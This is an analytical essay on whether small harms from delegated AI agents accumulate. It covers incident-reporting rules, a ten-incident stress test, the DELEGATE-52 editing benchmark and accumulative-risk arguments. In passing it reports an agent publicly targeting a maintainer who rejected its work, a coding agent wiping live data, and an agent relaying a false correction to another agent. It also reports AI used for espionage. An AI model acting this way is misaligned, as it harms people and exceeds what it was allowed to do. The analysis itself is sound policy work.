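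California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its reporting duties began on January 1, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state must produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates frontier developers, not businesses like the shop.

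The refund error is therefore a small harm under the AI Act and SB 53, as premise 3 requires. We can't learn from these laws how often such errors happen. Their reporting deadlines start only when someone learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for small harms won't miss a deadline for reporting them.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they should. They drew up their own framework from AI laws and from reporting rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. It sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call only for support or shared information ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). The framework has eight criteria, one of them in two parts. This is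 how they would probably apply to the shop's 10,000 underpayments:

| Criterion | Question | Underpayments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? | Yes, if one old document caused them |
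| 5a. Type of harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Yes |
| 5b. Severity | Is the harm severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? | No |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? | No |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries? | No, because the harm occurred |

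The framework would discard the underpayments even after grouping them. That is sensible, because a $40,000 loss at one shop doesn't need an international response.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the framework to ten incidents on paper. For each one, they asked whether it would have been escalated, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

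| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns using AI-generated news; Russian websites that fed propaganda into AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
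| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military AI targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked reliably for severe incidents with a clear start and an identifiable role for AI. The espionage case, for example, triggered immediate escalation. The exposed database did limited damage but could have led to far more, so the near-miss criterion produced an alert. The framework discarded the ricin plot because investigators hadn't confirmed that AI played any part, the military case because an exclusion covered it, and the school shooting because AI could have helped detect it but didn't cause it.

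The deepfake and psychological harm cases were harder to assess. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a person would have come to harm without the chatbot. Both cases escalated because criterion 4 let the assessors judge many minor events together.

Even then, both cases were hard to rate for severity. By the scale's written descriptions, each reached level 3 in several types of harm but no higher in any, and the scale has no way to combine these scores into a level 4. Gomez and colleagues still record both as escalated on their aggregate severity, so the result seems to depend heavily on judgement.

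They identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection:

1. **Confirmed harm as a condition for early warnings.** A developer may see its model help someone build a weapon but never learn what the person did next. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. In SB 53, only the trigger for deceptive models works without confirmed harm.
2. **Assessment of one incident at a time.** SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The AI Act mentions effects that spread at scale but doesn't turn this into a test for patterns.
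3. **Thresholds that are impractical.** A developer can't read an infringement of fundamental rights directly from its logs. SB 53's limits are easy to measure but so high that they would miss a data breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users.
4. **Rules for events applied to continuous harms.** Some harms have no distinct start or end, so there is no single incident to report.

All four patterns depend partly on what data a company has and how the rules define harm. Gomez and colleagues conclude that better triggers won't help if nobody has defined the harm or collected the necessary data. Incidents may also go unreported because the early signs of most are visible mainly to developers, who have the least incentive to report them.

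Gomez and colleagues used a small sample of ten incidents, chosen to cover particular risks, so the five escalations don't show how often incidents deserve escalation. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. They also tested their own framework, so their criticisms of the AI Act and SB 53 depend partly on how they read those laws, as of April 2026. They say in one place that SB 53's trigger for stolen weights includes property damage, citing a section in the law's whistleblower chapter, but the definition that governs reports to the state covers only death and bodily injury.

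None of the ten incidents resembled a routine refund error. The test is good evidence that assessing incidents one by one can hide a large harm, but it is weaker evidence about losses of a few dollars.

### How DORA groups incidents

EU financial regulation already has a rule for grouping incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms deal with technology failures, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out which ones they must report as major. Incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

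- They have occurred at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such groups every month, although the rule exempts microenterprises and certain other firms. An incident counts as major only if it affects a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation. It must also either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or pass at least two of six thresholds.

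Suppose a bank's agent handles 500,000 refunds a year in one EU country, or about 1,370 a day. The service has 200,000 customers. Over six months, the agent underpays 500 customers by €4 each because its search keeps returning the same outdated document.

| Criterion | Threshold | One error | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of financial counterparts, over 10% of an average day's transactions by number or value, or any client of particular importance | No | Yes, because 500 is more than 137 (10% of a day's refunds) |
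| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | No | Only if enough customers notice |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in a critical service | Yes, if nobody corrects it within a day | Yes |
| Geography | Impact in two or more EU countries | No | No |
| Data | Damage to data that affects business objectives or compliance, or a malicious intrusion | No | No |
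| Cost | Over €100,000 in costs and losses to the firm | No | No |

A single error passes only one threshold, so the bank doesn't have to report it. Together, the 500 errors pass two, so on a literal reading they are a major incident, even though the customers have lost only €2,000.

Now suppose the 500 errors have unrelated root causes. For example, the model misread a complaint in one case, and someone had entered the wrong price in another. The bank therefore has to assess each error separately and reports none, even though its customers have lost the same €2,000.

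This difference reflects the rule's purpose, which is to identify significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, not to measure customers' total losses. According to the regulation, recurring incidents with a similar cause can reveal such weaknesses. The cost threshold includes only the firm's own costs and losses, so an underpayment counts towards it only once the bank compensates the customer or incurs another cost.

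DORA wouldn't apply to the shop, which isn't a financial firm, and it may not fit the bank's errors perfectly. The text quoted by Springlex (2025) defines a technology incident as one that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and the bank could argue that reading an outdated document didn't do that. But banks' reporting duties also cover operational incidents related to payments, which seem closer to a refund error.

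Another EU rule, on cybersecurity, groups incidents more narrowly. It also requires at least two occurrences within six months with the same apparent root cause, but according to Springlex (2024), the incidents must together meet a test of financial loss. So the bank's errors couldn't qualify on duration and transaction numbers alone.

### What counts as the same cause

The second condition gives a firm some discretion. Suppose the bank's outdated document has four incorrect paragraphs, each responsible for 125 errors. If the bank treats the document as the cause, it has one group of 500 and must report it. If it treats each paragraph as a separate cause, it has four groups of 125, each below the threshold of 137 transactions, and need not report any of them. At the other extreme, a cause as broad as "AI error" would combine failures that have nothing else in common.

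Gomez and colleagues' framework sorts root causes into technical, capability and contextual categories, each with its own time window. The categories give assessors a common vocabulary, but the bank's errors could fit two of them. The old document is a contextual cause, while the model's failure to detect that it was old could be a capability problem.

DORA's word "apparent" helps keep costs down, because the bank doesn't need a tested explanation for each error. The replay tests described earlier cost about $4 a case, so testing 500 errors would cost around $2,000, roughly what the customers lost. But a lower standard of proof makes it easier for a firm and its supervisor to disagree about the cause. A reasonable compromise would be to group errors provisionally by the document, model version or tool they share, then replay a sample if the group comes close to the threshold.

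Errors at different firms can also have the same cause. If 20 similar banks bought the same agent and it made 100 errors at each, no bank would have enough errors to pass the transaction threshold. Each bank applies DORA's grouping rule only to its own incidents, so the 2,000 errors would never be grouped together. Only the supplier or a regulator with data from several banks could connect them.

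### Standing conditions and tolerances

Grouping requires separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term **standing condition** for a continuing, low-severity harm across a large population, with no distinct start or end. Their examples include psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual loss of reliable information. Unlike a hazard, a standing condition is already causing harm.

Rules designed for discrete events work badly for small harms that accumulate. A chatbot used around the world may always be causing some harm in more than one country. A rule would require constant escalation if it counted this as a trigger and none if it didn't.

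Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes instead. Financial firms already compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators and developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, because companies may measure similar problems in different ways. They would then need continuous measurements rather than occasional studies. Finally, they would set limits for sudden jumps, sustained increases and absolute levels.

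Refund errors are not a true standing condition, since each has a date and an amount, but they are easy to count. Suppose the shop audits 1,000 random refunds a month and normally finds about 20 underpayments. Random variation has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

With a tolerance of three standard deviations above the baseline, the shop would have to report any month in which audits found 34 or more underpayments. If the error rate doubled to 4%, this would happen in about 85% of months. If the rate rose to only 2.5%, it would happen in about one month in 20, although the agent would be underpaying another 2,500 customers a year. A limit on sustained increases would help catch this smaller increase, because the audits would find about 300 underpayments over a full year instead of 240, which would probably exceed a yearly limit set in the same way.

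Some of the tools needed for reporting thresholds already exist. A Spanish regulator's guide for high-risk systems recommends tracking performance indicators and setting automatic alerts for changes, according to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. But these alerts are meant to help providers manage their own systems, and a provider could receive one without having to report anything to a regulator.

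### Burden, trivial reports and tolerances set by firms

The simplest alternative, making every harm reportable, would require the shop to file 10,000 reports a year about one fault. At ten minutes per report, an official would need nearly 1,700 hours to read them all and could overlook a more dangerous incident among them. High thresholds are a reasonable response to this problem, even if they leave small harms out.

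Grouping reduces the burden considerably, because the shop could send a single report with the number of errors, the total loss and the suspected cause. Under DORA's rules, firms must similarly report qualifying recurring incidents in aggregate. The firm still has to record its small errors and check them for patterns. This adds little work if a shop already compares every refund with its policy, but much more if it would have to start auditing.

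Even grouped reports can be trivial. In the bank example, 138 errors would pass the transaction threshold with a total loss of €552. A rule for AI agents could also require a minimum total loss to customers, with an exception for harms that money doesn't measure well, such as discrimination. Unlike DORA's cost threshold, this minimum would have to count customers' losses directly. Otherwise, an agent that saved its operator money by underpaying people would look harmless.

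Firms that set their own tolerances can also use them to avoid reporting a growing problem. Suppose the shop must report when its error rate rises 25% or more above a baseline, but resets that baseline each year to the previous year's rate. If the rate rose by just under 25% each year, it would go from 2% to about 6% in five years without a report. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions and monitoring, developers will implicitly choose their own baselines.

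A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline and requiring approval to change it. It would also need to set an upper limit on the harm itself. If reports were required only when the error rate changed, the shop could underpay 10,000 customers a year without reporting it, as long as its rate stayed at 2%.

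## How small harms add up

Steady, unreported losses like these matter only if small harms together amount to a material loss or permanently damage something (premise 4). Losses can add up, arrive in clusters, compound when later work builds on earlier mistakes, or push something past the point where it fails.

### What counts as a small harm

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI harms, negative impacts that have occurred, from AI risks, harms that might occur. Near misses therefore don't count as harms. Measuring a real loss also requires a comparison.

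Compared with what the shop owed them, its customers lost $40,000 in a year. To find how much of that is due to delegation, the shop also needs the human baseline mentioned earlier. Suppose the clerks who used to handle refunds underpaid 1% of customers by the same amount. The loss due to delegation is then

(agent's error rate − clerks' error rate) × refunds × loss per error = (0.02 − 0.01) × 500,000 × $4 = $20,000

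The shop still owes its customers $40,000, but the clerks would have caused half of that loss anyway. If the clerks' error rate had been 3%, delegating to the agent would have saved customers $20,000. Even then, customers who write poor English could be worse off if the agent's errors fall mainly on them and the clerks' errors were random.

The agent may also have helped the people it harmed. If it paid the lamp customer two days sooner than a clerk would have, that makes up for a little of the $4 loss. The wages the shop saved don't reduce the customer's loss, because the shop keeps them. An organisation should therefore report the gross loss first, then subtract only benefits that went to the person who lost money.

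A small harm caused by delegation is thus a loss that somebody suffered, that they probably wouldn't have suffered without the agent, that outweighs what the agent did for them, and that is too minor to trigger a report or investigation. Here is how three cases fare:

| | $4 underpayment | Ten minutes of a volunteer's time | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent applied the wrong refund rule | The maintainer of a free software project read a worthless change that an agent had submitted | A coding agent wiped a company's live data |
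| Without the agent | A clerk might have made the same error | People submit worthless changes too, but probably fewer | The data would almost certainly still exist |
| Benefit to the same person | A faster refund | None, unless the change fixes something | Faster coding, worth far less than the data |
| Triggers a report or investigation | No | No | Yes, at least within the company |
| Small harm | Yes, if a clerk would have paid correctly | Yes, if nobody would have submitted it by hand | No |

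Losing the database would be a small harm if it were a test copy that staff could restore in ten minutes. The size of the harm depends on the backup as much as on what the agent did. Large losses also need a separate total. If a company lost one database worth $500,000 and underpaid customers by $40,000, the combined $540,000 would be a poor measure of small harms.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

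Some effects are too small for anyone to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether acts with such effects can be wrong because of the harm they do together. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end each victim is in severe pain.

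The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

A company whose agent takes a fraction of a cent from one customer's account a million times is like the original torturers. It can't excuse the total by saying that each deduction was too small to notice. If a thousand companies' agents each contribute a little to the same person's loss, the case is like the revised method, and it is harder to say what any one company did wrong.

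Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, replies that truly imperceptible contributions can't add up to severe pain. If a victim reports no pain at the first setting and agony at the last, the report must change somewhere in between, so some turn of the switch makes a difference, even if nobody knows which. Each torturer risks causing that change, and ordinary reasoning about risk explains why the act is wrong. This reply works well if the reports change sharply at some point, but it is less convincing if they are vague or vary from moment to moment.

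The refund error differs from both of Parfit's cases because the losses fall on 10,000 separate people. Nobody loses more than $4, so no victim corresponds to the one in severe pain. Some people think that many tiny losses to different people never matter as much as one grave loss. Parfit's example doesn't refute this view, but the shop would owe the money even if the view were correct.

### Adding

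The coverage example earlier involved a company whose agents took 1,000,000 actions in a quarter, each with a 0.0005 probability of harm. If each harmful action costs someone $40, then

expected loss = 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × $40 = $20,000

The loss averages two cents per action. The company's checks flagged 84 of the 500 harmful actions, and reversing those would still leave a loss of $16,640. A large company would hardly notice this sum, but if 1,000 similar companies used agents built on the same model, together they would lose $20 million a quarter before any reversals.

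Lost time adds up in the same way. ITPro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* mentions a study in which workers wasted half a day each week fixing "workslop" (poor work made with AI). In a company with 1,000 such workers, that would be 500 working days a week. The study concerns AI-made work in general, and the figure doesn't subtract the time AI saved.

Harms can be added together only if they are measured in a common unit. An organisation can convert minutes to dollars using an hourly wage, but it can't add severity ratings, on which even experts disagree. Vei and colleagues recommend ranking harms instead. Ranks are more robust than ratings, but they can't be added either, because five harms at level 1 don't amount to one at level 5. Premise 4 therefore requires data on money, time or numbers of people, which most incident databases don't record consistently.

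### Clustering

The expected loss is $20,000 whether or not the errors are correlated, but correlation changes how far the loss in any one quarter is likely to be from that average.

Let *n* be the number of actions and *p* the probability that each is harmful. An action counts as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the actions are independent, their variances add:

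variance of the number of harmful actions = *np*(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 ≈ 500

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 22.4 harmful actions, or $894 at $40 each. In nearly every quarter, the harm would cost between $17,000 and $23,000.

Now suppose that any two actions have a correlation of *ρ*. Each ordered pair of different actions adds a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*), and there are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs. The variance becomes

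*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* = 0.001, the bracket is about 1,001, so the standard deviation rises by a factor of √1,001 ≈ 31.6, from $894 to about $28,300. A tiny correlation has such a large effect because there are almost a trillion pairs.

A correlation of 0.001 is strong for such a rare event. If one action is known to be harmful, the probability that another is also harmful triples, from 0.0005 to about 0.0015. This could happen if the agent reads an outdated document in one quarter out of three. It would then take about 1,500 harmful actions in that quarter, costing $60,000, and none in the other two. The average is still $20,000 per quarter, and the standard deviation is again about $28,300.

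An audit in a quiet quarter would find nothing wrong. The loss also wouldn't become more predictable if the agents took more actions. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 4.5% of the expected loss, and ten times as many actions would reduce it to 1.4%. With this correlation, it stays at about 141% of the expected loss however many actions the agents take.

Some evidence suggests that outdated text can produce clusters of this kind. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), researchers gave models an outdated note and no current note to correct it. Every model tended to follow the outdated note, with reliance between 69% and 97%. The stronger models did much better when they also had a current note. The models were small and the task was artificial, but the result suggests that switching models may not break up a cluster if both models read the same document.

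### Compounding

Harm compounds when an agent works on something it has already damaged. If each edit to a document destroys 0.5% of whatever is still intact, then after 100 edits the intact share is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If each of 100 edits destroys 0.5% of a document's remaining content, the document loses 39% of its content in total. It would lose 50% if each edit destroyed 0.5% of the original. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one, and accepts differences of up to 1%, would approve all 100 edits. Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the loss.

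Damage can also grow when mistakes spread. If a company has ten records with a wrong address and agents copy the error into 10% more records each month, it will have about 98 such records after two years.

An average loss of 0.5% per edit could also come from rare, large errors. One edit in 40 could destroy 20% of the document while the other 39 do no damage. The expected amount left after 100 edits is the same 61%, but about 8% of documents would be undamaged. A check that flagged any loss above 10% would catch every damaging edit in this case, but none if every edit lost 0.5%. Only an experiment can show which pattern real agents follow.

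### The DELEGATE-52 experiment

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes such an experiment, run at Microsoft Research. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers document editing in 52 fields, from accounting and Python programming to music notation and recipes. It has 310 work environments, each with real documents from the internet, five to ten editing tasks, and related documents that the model doesn't need.

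Every task comes with an instruction to undo it. In one, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so the researchers didn't need to write a correct answer for each task. They compared the final document with the original, using a different program for each kind of document. The recipe program, for example, bases 40% of the score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. It lowers the score if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg.

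The researchers tested 19 models on ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The models lost half of the content on average, and the three best lost about a quarter:

| Model | Intact after 2 interactions | Intact after 20 | Prediction if every round trip did equal damage | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
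|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

The prediction applies each model's loss on the first round trip to all ten. All three models did better than predicted, so the simple compounding formula overstates their losses. But the losses continued when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

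Critical failures, meaning drops of at least ten points in one round trip, accounted for more than 80% of the loss for every model. The models preserved documents almost perfectly in some rounds and lost 10 to 30 points or more in others. Laban and colleagues conclude that the loss was not "death by a thousand cuts". Better models had critical failures later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

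DELEGATE-52 is good evidence that damage accumulates over long delegated work, but most of that damage came from a few large errors, which is awkward for premise 4. A user who saw that 20% of a ledger was wrong after one edit would investigate. It is less clear that anyone would see it, because the best models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, and wrong numbers are harder to notice than missing pages. Deletions explained only 22–27% of the loss for Anthropic's two models.

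Several conditions changed the results:

- Larger documents suffered more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% of those ten times as long.
- Varied work did more damage. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% when it repeated one task and 66.9% when it alternated between several.
- Giving four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code made them worse by about six points on average.
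- Python was the only field in which most models preserved at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

Results on short tests did not reliably predict results on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two interactions, but after 20, GPT-5 preserved 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64.1%.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers only editing, and only edits that a model can reverse. They can't tell whether an error occurred when the model made the edit or when it reversed it. A high score also doesn't prove that the model did the task well, because a lazy edit is easier to undo. They did not test a state-of-the-art agent system, and nobody corrected the models as they worked. But real documents are often longer and real projects can involve more than 20 interactions, and both longer documents and more interactions made the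 results worse.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage by verifying results. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the post gives no figures for them. Laban also told IT Brew, in *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, that the results don't reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, from November 2024, preserved 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%.

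*DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark, found a similar problem with a different method. Agents often lost track of the document as a whole while making edits that looked plausible locally, leaving outdated parts in place or breaking formulas.

### Crossing a threshold

Some things withstand repeated strain until they fail. Suppose a customer returns 12 items a year and will leave the shop after two underpayments. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least two errors is

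1 − 0.98¹² − 12 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹ ≈ 2.3%

If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance rises to 8.1%, about three and a half times as high. The money lost only doubles, so a forecast based on that loss would underestimate how many customers leave. This assumes that customers notice the errors. If they don't, the shop keeps their trust until somebody publishes the total, and then it may lose many customers at once.

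The volunteer maintainer is a clearer case of a shared resource. She has five hours a week for the project, and each worthless submission takes ten minutes, so six take an hour. If her limit is half her project time, the sixteenth submission in a week would make her quit, even if each of the 16 came from a different company's agent. The submissions would take 160 minutes of her time that week, but every company that relies on the software would lose its maintainer.

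Kagan's reasoning about risk applies here. If her departure would cost users $100,000 and one submission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, the expected harm from that submission is $100, far more than ten minutes of her time is worth.

Staff skill could fail in a similar way. Clerks who stop handling refunds may gradually forget the exceptions to the policy. The shop wouldn't notice until the agent broke down and the clerks had to take over. By then the people who could have retrained them may have left.

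These examples show how a threshold could turn small harms into a large one, but not that any real threshold is near. To show that, someone would have to measure how maintainers, customers or clerks respond to increasing strain, because the claim that one more could be too many applies to almost anything.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the threshold idea to civilisation as a whole. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Researchers usually picture a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh argues that a series of lesser disruptions could lead to the same outcome:

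1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, which may be minor at first.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so disruptions spread between them along particular routes.
3. Disruptions from different sources amplify each other, and their joint effect exceeds the sum of the parts.
4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself.
5. A triggering event then causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

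The first step is easy to accept. The second has precedents outside AI, and Kasirzadeh cites the failure of one power station spreading through an electrical grid. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, and the support for them is mainly theoretical. Some disruptions could weaken each other instead. A run of minor frauds, for example, might lead banks to adopt checks that prevent a major one. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects fragility to increase overall.

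To illustrate the argument, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario isn't evidence that such a chain of events is likely.

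Kasirzadeh's argument also starts from disruptions much larger than a missing four dollars, such as mass unemployment and attacks on national infrastructure. These would not escape investigation, and they are small only compared with the end of civilisation. The argument therefore supports the idea that harms can interact, but it doesn't connect routine errors by agents to a collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections to the theory. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But connections can also help a society recover, for example by bringing in aid. The second objection is that the theory is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh responds that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor for warning signs.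 This is a fair reason for research, but researchers can't yet use the theory to estimate how close a system is to failing. Kasirzadeh leaves the thresholds for later work and says that models of the feedback involved still need testing.

Premise 4 is a much weaker claim than this. It would be true if agents' small errors cost a company a material sum or drove away the maintainers of one important project.

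### The comparison with social media

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* builds on Kasirzadeh's work but concentrates on gradual changes in people. Its central claim, the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis", is that safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. The argument has four steps.

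The paper begins by arguing that a catastrophe is easy to picture, whereas a gradual change may have no moment that attracts attention, no obvious cause and no agreed measure. This is convincing, but it supports premise 5 more than premise 4. As the paper says, a harm can be hard to see without being insignificant, but it can also be hard to see because it is tiny or doesn't exist.

The paper then presents social media as evidence that individually acceptable items can form a harmful pattern. Every post in a feed may follow the rules while the feed as a whole shows someone only one point of view. The paper cites Brady and colleagues, who found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. It also cites Beyens and colleagues, who studied how adolescents' social media use related to their well-being from moment to moment. The association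 was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest, so an average could hide a group that suffers. These studies support the claim that feedback and individual differences matter, but they don't measure the total harm from social media.

The third step applies these mechanisms to conversational AI. A feed selects from existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to a user's latest objection, remember the objection next week and use it when the conversation turns to another subject. The paper hypothesizes that this tightens the feedback loop. Its main example is an assistant that keeps agreeing with someone about a personal conflict. The user returns and discloses more, and the assistant could later exploit those details. No study cited in the paper has observed the whole sequence.

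The evidence on how AI use affects people is mixed. According to the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of interaction with overly agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignments had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

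Developers should study sustained use as well as individual answers, and keep safeguards in proportion to the evidence. This holds even if the harms turn out to be modest, because tests of single answers can't reveal them. The paper doesn't assume that repeated use is harmful, and notes that it can also help people learn or feel less lonely.

Most of this concerns people talking to an assistant, not agents that issue refunds. The closest parallel is an institution that reinforces a bias in its decisions by repeatedly following similar AI recommendations. The paper raises that possibility but doesn't test it.

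### Errors that are corrected, insured or outweighed

Small harms accumulate only if people don't correct them fast enough. The shop's agent makes about 833 underpayments a month. If the shop finds and repays 10% of the outstanding ones each month, the number still outstanding levels off at

833 / 0.10 ≈ 8,300 customers

Together they would be owed about $33,000. If the shop repaid half of them each month, their number would level off at about 1,700. Without any correction, it would keep growing.

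In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, a post on his personal blog, Danjou argues that software teams already know how to do this. They long ago stopped trusting human programmers blindly and introduced automated tests and linters, which scan code for mistakes. Danjou wants companies to apply the same checks to agents, because people reviewing mostly correct work are bad at spotting a rare error. Such checks work well for code and refunds but less well for reports and contracts, where no test can establish that every sentence still means what it should. A data scientist quoted by IT Brew recommends checking the word count of documents that shouldn't change, which would catch deletions but not a wrong figure.

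Corrections can also cause damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely tells them that their work is wrong. In one case, a user pasted in a claim that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, only an external treasury feed could show such a change. GPT-5.6 Sol still told a second agent to enter 0.88, which it did. In a live system, this one false correction would leave everyone who later converted $1,000 short by €40.

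Insurance only partly solves the clustering problem. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies like the one in the clustering example, with a total expected loss of $2 million a quarter. If their bad quarters are unrelated, the standard deviation is about $283,000, and the insurer can set a price with some confidence. If all 100 use the same agent and have their bad quarters together, the standard deviation is about $2.8 million, and a bad quarter costs $6 million. Insurance would also protect the companies before their customers, because a customer who doesn't know that $4 is missing can't claim it.

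The benefits of agents may be much larger than the harms. If the refund agent saves each customer five minutes, and their time is worth $12 an hour, the 500,000 customers gain $500,000 a year and lose $40,000. That is a good reason to keep the agent, and it means the $40,000 loss doesn't prove that delegation was a mistake. But it doesn't justify leaving the error alone, because the shop could correct the refund rule without slowing the agent.

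The benefits of agents do less to offset a harm when the loss is permanent. If the volunteer maintainer quits, the time other companies saved by using agents won't keep her software up to date.

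## Evidence that would confirm or refute the pattern

A new measurement could probably reveal whether small harms add up to a loss. Existing data can't settle the question because, by premise 5, the absence of a visible loss in that data isn't evidence either way.

Suppose an audit would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harm if the loss were as large as a proponent claims. If the audit finds none, the likelihood ratio introduced earlier is 0.05 divided by a number close to 1. Someone who had given a loss that large a 50% chance should now give it about 5%.

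The proponent has to say in advance which harm, which people, which period and how large a loss the claim covers. Otherwise, the proponent could answer any contrary result by saying that the harm must be at another company or of another kind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* likewise requires an assessment to specify an adverse outcome and examine its relationship to AI use.

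### What a doubled count can mean

The number of harms an organisation detects depends on four quantities:

detected harm = exposure × harm rate × coverage × sensitivity

In the earlier example of a million actions, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.28 × 0.60 = 84. If the company detects 168 harmful actions in a later quarter, any of the middle four rows below could explain it:

| What changed | Actions | Harm rate | Coverage | Sensitivity | Detected | Occurred |
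|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 28% | 60% | 84 | 500 |
| Agents did twice as much | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 28% | 60% | 168 | 1,000 |
| Each action became twice as risky | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 60% | 168 | 1,000 |
| The company checked twice as much | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 56% | 60% | 168 | 500 |
| It checked more, with better checks | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 42% | 80% | 168 | 500 |
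| Agents did twice as much and coverage halved | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 14% | 60% | 84 | 1,000 |

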